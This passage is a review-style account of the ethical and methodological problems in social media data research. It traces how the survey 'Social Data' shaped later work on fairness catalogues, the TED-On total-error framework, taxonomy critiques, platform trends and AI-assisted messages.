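Olteanu and colleagues say that studying social data is arguably research on human subjects, even when the posts are public, because the records represent people. But the typical harm is a breach of privacy, whereas a medical treatment can cause severe and sometimes irreversible injury. They suggest that an ethics review designed for social data may be more suitable than one designed for medicine. They organise the ethical problems under three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1978 US statement on the ethics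 of research with human subjects.

**Autonomy** means respecting people's capacity to decide for themselves, usually by obtaining their informed consent. Researchers can hardly ask millions of users for consent, but Olteanu and colleagues argue that a public post does not imply it. For example, someone who posts personal details while asking for help in a disaster has a particular audience in mind. Accepting a platform's terms of use is not enough either, because users cannot tell from a vague clause about research what a particular study involves.

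In early 2012 researchers changed the mix of emotional posts in Facebook users' feeds to see whether the users' own posts would change. They published the results in 2014, and critics objected that the users had not agreed to an experiment that could affect their mood. The study was comparable to a clinical trial because the researchers intervened in what people saw. The comparison fits less well when a researcher only downloads old posts, because the main risk then is what happens to the data afterwards.

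**Beneficence** requires researchers to weigh a study's benefits against its possible harms. Removing names from a dataset may not protect the people in it. Netflix released its subscribers' film ratings without names for a competition to improve its recommendations. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that they could identify some subscribers by matching these ratings to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. A few harmless public reviews could therefore reveal ratings a person meant to keep private. Accurate research can also cause harm if others use its methods to manipulate voters or track protesters.

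**Justice** concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits. Researchers have far more data about wealthy countries, so they may work on problems such as finding a restaurant and neglect the needs of poorer communities. The people whose posts they study seldom see the results or have a say in how others use them. Publishing the data would let more people benefit but would also make individuals easier to identify. The survey recommends discussion and ethics board review for such conflicts, but gives no general rule for resolving them.

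## What did later work take from the survey, and where does it fall short?

Judging by citations, some of the survey's earliest users were researchers on fairness in machine learning, who study how software trained on data comes to treat some people worse than others. Citations are better evidence of influence than similar content, since many papers list biases in data and two lists may look alike simply because they describe the same problems.

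*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) catalogues biases that can make machine learning software unfair. It takes its definitions of population, behavioural, content production, linking and temporal bias from *Social Data*. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) includes the same five biases and cites *Social Data* for each. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) cites it for population, content production and temporal bias in the text used to train language models.

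Later papers changed some of the survey's definitions. In the survey, linking bias means that networks built from connections, interactions or activity differ in their attributes. Mehrabi and colleagues added that these networks "misrepresent the true behavior of the users". Researchers can apply the original definition by comparing networks with one another, but to apply the new one they need to know the users' true behaviour. Kheya and colleagues credit the survey with a definition that includes true behaviour, so they probably took the wording from Mehrabi and colleagues, whose catalogue they also cite.

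The definition of temporal bias lost more of its meaning in later work. The survey defines it as any systematic distortion in users or behaviour over time, but Görge and colleagues shorten this to data "from a prior time period". Under their definition, a dataset collected last weekend would not count as biased, even if people behave differently on weekdays.

### Research validity and fairness

*Social Data* explains which kinds of research each bias threatens. For example, it cites a study in which German Twitter users used hashtags more often than others, while Korean users replied more. This matters to a researcher who compares interest in a topic across countries by counting hashtags, but hardly to one who studies only German users. The fairness catalogues keep each bias's name and definition and add an example, but they don't explain which research questions it affects. A reader could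 easily mistake the difference between German and Korean users for a harm, although nobody is treated unfairly.

Kheya and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that "bias is the issue, and fairness is the solution." The survey's definition of data bias doesn't settle what is fair, and representative data can still lead to results that many people consider unfair. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a 2018 image search for chief executives, which showed few women because women held only about 5% of those jobs at Fortune 500 companies. They call this historical bias. They had to take that category from another paper because the survey's definition doesn't cover a sample that reflects the world accurately.

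The two aims can conflict. Görge and colleagues define representation bias as social groups not being equally represented. In a collection of English text, they counted 235,461 words for women and 592,243 for men, so words for women made up 28% of the total. Their measure treats an even split as ideal and gave the collection a score of 0.22, the distance between 28% and 50%. They then added rewritten sentences, which lowered the score to 0.08. That may be sensible for training a language model, but balancing the data would make it less representative for a researcher who wanted to know how often people write about women.

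Balanced data did not reliably produce less biased models either. On one benchmark, where zero means no measured bias, a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored −4.75 before further training, −1.55 after training on the balanced text, and −1.16 after training on the original, unbalanced text. The further training itself explains the improvement, and the balancing added nothing on this test. Results on other models and benchmarks were mixed. Researchers therefore need to test whether a bias in the data affects the outcome they care about, because its inclusion in a catalogue doesn't show that it does.

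The fairness researchers were answering a different question from Olteanu and colleagues and did not have to keep the original framework. They also spread a shared vocabulary, which Olteanu and colleagues had found missing. Still, anyone who finds "behavioural bias" in a fairness catalogue should check the survey before using the term to judge a study.

### Measurement and representation

In *TED-On*, the social scientists Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) call the survey "highly comprehensive" but object that it does not connect its material to total survey error, the framework survey methodologists use to list every source of error in an estimate. Pollsters have spent decades on problems such as incomplete lists of voters and misleading questions, and researchers who use social data face similar ones.

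Sen and colleagues adapted the framework to digital traces. They define an error as the difference between the value a researcher obtains and the true value. Errors can be random or systematic, and they call only the systematic ones "bias". They divide errors into measurement errors, which come from capturing the concept badly, and representation errors, which come from observing the wrong people. Researchers can ask whether each decision affects the traces, such as posts and clicks, or the users who left them.

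Sen and colleagues apply this to a 2014 study in which Aron Culotta used tweets to estimate 27 health statistics, including obesity and diabetes, for the 100 most populous counties in the United States. Culotta collected tweets with location data, analysed their wording with two standard word lists and averaged the results by county. He also used software to infer users' gender and ethnicity so that he could give more weight to groups underrepresented on Twitter.

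| Stage | Measurement error | Representation error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Twitter | The limit of 140 characters restricted what people could write about their health | Twitter users differ from the county's residents |
| Collecting tweets | Relevant tweets without location data are missing | People who share their location differ from other users, and some are only visiting |
| Processing | The word lists miss hashtags and other social media language | Software misjudges some users' gender or ethnicity, and users it can't classify drop out |
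| Analysis | Very active users could dominate the result, which Culotta prevented by adjusting for each user's activity | Gender and ethnicity may not fully explain who joins Twitter |

Before any of these stages, researchers have to decide what a tweet about diabetes means. The writer may have the disease, know somebody who does or just be thinking about it.

A hypothetical county shows why the division is useful. Suppose half the adults are young and half are old, and 4% of the young and 16% of the old have diabetes. The true rate is 10%. If 80% of the county's Twitter users are young, the rate among users is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 16% = 6.4%. Weighting the two age groups equally brings it back to 10%. Now suppose only one in four users with diabetes mentions it. The researcher observes 1.6% before weighting and 2.5% after. Weighting removes the representation error, but the measurement error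 leaves the estimate at a quarter of the true rate.

Sen and colleagues' definitions suggest that most of the survey's ten categories fall under either representation error or measurement error, though they don't sort the categories this way themselves. Population bias and non-individual accounts mainly cause representation errors. Functional and normative biases mainly cause measurement errors, since a platform's design and customs change what people post. Content production bias, linking bias and redundancy are also mostly measurement problems.

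Behavioural, temporal and external biases each include both measurement problems and sampling problems. For example, users who fear harassment may tone down their posts, so researchers measure their opinions badly, or stop posting altogether and disappear from the sample. *Social Data* classifies both as behavioural bias, although weighting can help only with the missing users. Similarly, temporal bias covers both changes in who uses a platform and changes in how the same people use it.

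TED-On has a narrower purpose than the survey. It is for studies that estimate something about a population beyond the platform, so it is less useful for Type I research on the platforms themselves. It is also less helpful on confounding, and Sen and colleagues refer readers to the survey for a fuller discussion of ethics.

It also can't help much when researchers can't see individual users. In another case study, researchers estimated flu levels from the number of times people viewed 32 Wikipedia articles. Nobody outside Wikipedia could tell whether 100 views came from 100 readers or from a few who kept returning. Sen and colleagues could name the possible representation errors but had no way to measure them.

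TED-On has since become the basis for practical tools. *The KODAQS Toolbox* (2026), from the German social science institute GESIS, presents seven tools for checking the quality of digital behavioural data and explains them in terms of TED-On's errors and stages. One compares different ways of cleaning social media text to show researchers how much their choice affects the result. Another, ValiText, helps them check whether a text-based measure captures the intended concept. GESIS's presentation does not mention *Social Data*. The toolbox is weak evidence of how widely researchers have adopted TED-On, because most of the team behind the framework worked at GESIS.

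### Objections to the taxonomy

The survey's categories overlap, so two reviewers could classify the same flaw differently. If a platform shrinks its text box and replies get shorter, one reviewer might record a functional bias and the other a content production bias. Nobody could then count how often each type occurs or add up their effects.

The best defence of the survey's overlapping categories is that it works as a checklist for reading and planning studies. Seeing the same problem under two headings takes researchers a few extra minutes, while missing it could lead them to publish a wrong result. Other frameworks overlap too. Sen and colleagues admit that labelling traces and calculating a measurement from them are often "highly intertwined", and Görge and colleagues say much the same of their own bias types. But the overlap is still a problem for anyone who wants to calculate a total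 error, because the components must not count the same error twice.

A more serious problem is that the survey's definition of data bias doesn't cover everything in its catalogue. The definition concerns unrepresentative samples, but the catalogue includes false Foursquare check-ins, which would mislead researchers even in a complete dataset.

The survey's definition could still cover false check-ins, because Olteanu and colleagues also let a sample represent a "reference behavior", and false check-ins would be unrepresentative of people's movements. But if "unrepresentative" can mean that a record is false, the definition covers nearly every possible error. The survey discusses mismeasurement separately under construct validity, so researchers who follow the whole framework are unlikely to miss it, though those who copy only the definition might. Sen and colleagues avoid this difficulty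 by defining error as a departure from the true value.

The third complaint is that the survey neither ranks problems by size nor gives a procedure for correcting them, so a researcher with limited time can't tell which of the ten categories to examine first. Olteanu and colleagues never promised such a procedure. They open with a remark by the physicist Ursula Franklin that not all problems can be solved, "but all problems can be illuminated." A general ranking would also be misleading. Spell-checkers, for instance, ruin the dyslexia study but help a researcher who searches posts for restaurant names.

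Standard corrections are also less dependable than they sound. In 2019 Pasek and colleagues weighted survey results on presidential approval to match Twitter's demographics, but the results still did not agree with approval on Twitter. Sen and colleagues suggest this is partly because people who tweet about the president differ from Twitter users in general. In 2022 Giorgi and colleagues found that demographic weighting does not necessarily improve predictions about a population.

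These failures explain why the survey offers no universal remedy, but it could have done more to help researchers measure how large a problem is in their own data. Researchers can, for instance, repeat an analysis with and without suspected bots, or with two different lists of search terms. If the result barely changes, they can move on to other problems. TED-On has the same gap, as Sen and colleagues leave quantifying and reducing errors to future work.

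### The four recommendations

The survey ends with suggestions for the field. Mayer and Pfeffer (2023), in *Critical data and algorithm studies*, an editorial on the collection of articles that includes the survey, summarise them as four recommendations:

- document datasets and models in detail
- study more platforms, topics, periods and groups of people
- make social software transparent enough for outsiders to audit
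- develop better guidelines, standards and methods

Work on documentation had begun before the survey appeared. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "Datasheets for Datasets", in which a dataset's creators explain why and how they collected it, what it contains and how others should use it. Sen and colleagues cite datasheets as a model for documenting research with digital traces. The GESIS toolbox now includes a template for such documentation, the Total Error Sheet for Datasets, in which researchers describe possible measurement and representation errors. This approach developed through the work of Gebru, Sen and their colleagues, and the survey is at most one influence among several.

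Researchers have also partly moved beyond Twitter. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* covers 2,139 contributions from 2007 to 2026 to ICWSM, the main conference on web and social media research. Twitter appeared in the titles or abstracts of 45.7% of contributions in 2012–2016 but only 24.8% in 2022–2026. Reddit rose from 1.2% to 15.4% over the same periods and slightly overtook Twitter in 2026. Studies that mention a platform may not use its data, however. The review does not cite the survey, and researchers had another strong reason to leave Twitter after it withdrew free access in 2023.

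The shift has not spread attention evenly across platforms. In 2026, Mastodon and Bluesky, two newer alternatives to Twitter, each appeared in only three of 186 contributions. Reddit was also convenient because Pushshift, a large public archive, had made its posts easier to obtain.

The review cites a 2024 study of the populations covered in 420 ICWSM papers from 2018 to 2022. About 37% of the papers covered only Western populations, compared with 76% at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and 84% at FAccT, a conference on fairness in algorithms. But most of the ICWSM studies still concerned countries that were richer, more educated and more industrialised than those studied at FAccT, so research that includes non-Western populations can still neglect poorer countries.

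The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the transparency the survey called for, although researchers have struggled to get data under it. They can also audit some systems from outside, as Chan and colleagues did in 2026 when they compared matched snapshots of Reddit's r/popular feed to estimate how a post's rise in the ranking affected the attention it then received.

Progress on standards is harder to judge. The share of ICWSM contributions with terms about measurement or validity in their titles or abstracts rose from 8.5% in 2007–2011 to 18.1% in 2022–2026. But it had already reached 15.1% in 2012–2016, so about two thirds of the increase came before the survey. Abstracts also grew from a median of 113 words in 2007 to 190 in 2026, which gave such terms more chances to appear, and a paper can mention validity without testing it.

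The review ends with a reporting checklist that addresses some of the objections to the survey's taxonomy. Under the checklist, researchers should state whom their study is about and how these people differ from the users they observed. They should explain why each trace measures the intended concept, and report how they collected the data and which posts were missing. For causal claims, they should describe the comparison group and the order of events. They should also run sensitivity tests, such as repeating the analysis with a different measure, to show how much a particular problem matters. Koustuv Saha and Eshwar Chandrasekharan, who wrote the review, present the checklist as an aid to reporting and warn that filling it in does not make a study valid.

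### Messages that people write with AI

In the checklist, Saha and Chandrasekharan ask researchers to document, where they can, how people produced the content, an issue that barely arose in 2019. Someone may write a message alone, choose one of several suggested replies, edit a draft from a language model or send the draft unchanged. The final text can look the same in each case, so researchers can no longer easily tell from it what the sender meant.

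In experiments published in 2023, Hohenstein and colleagues found that suggested replies changed the language people used and how their conversation partners judged them. In TED-On's terms, a researcher who infers the sender's mood from a message written with suggested replies risks a measurement error. Saha and Chandrasekharan recommend collecting other evidence, with consent, such as records of how people composed a message and their own accounts of what they meant.

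Language models also create a measurement problem for researchers, many of whom now use them to label posts. A model's labels can change with the wording of the instructions or a new version of the model, whereas a word list stays the same until someone edits it. Saha and Chandrasekharan cite a 2026 comparison by Cheng and Hale, in which language models identified moral themes in Chinese text better than local word lists did. Cheng and Hale still recommended that people check the models' labels.
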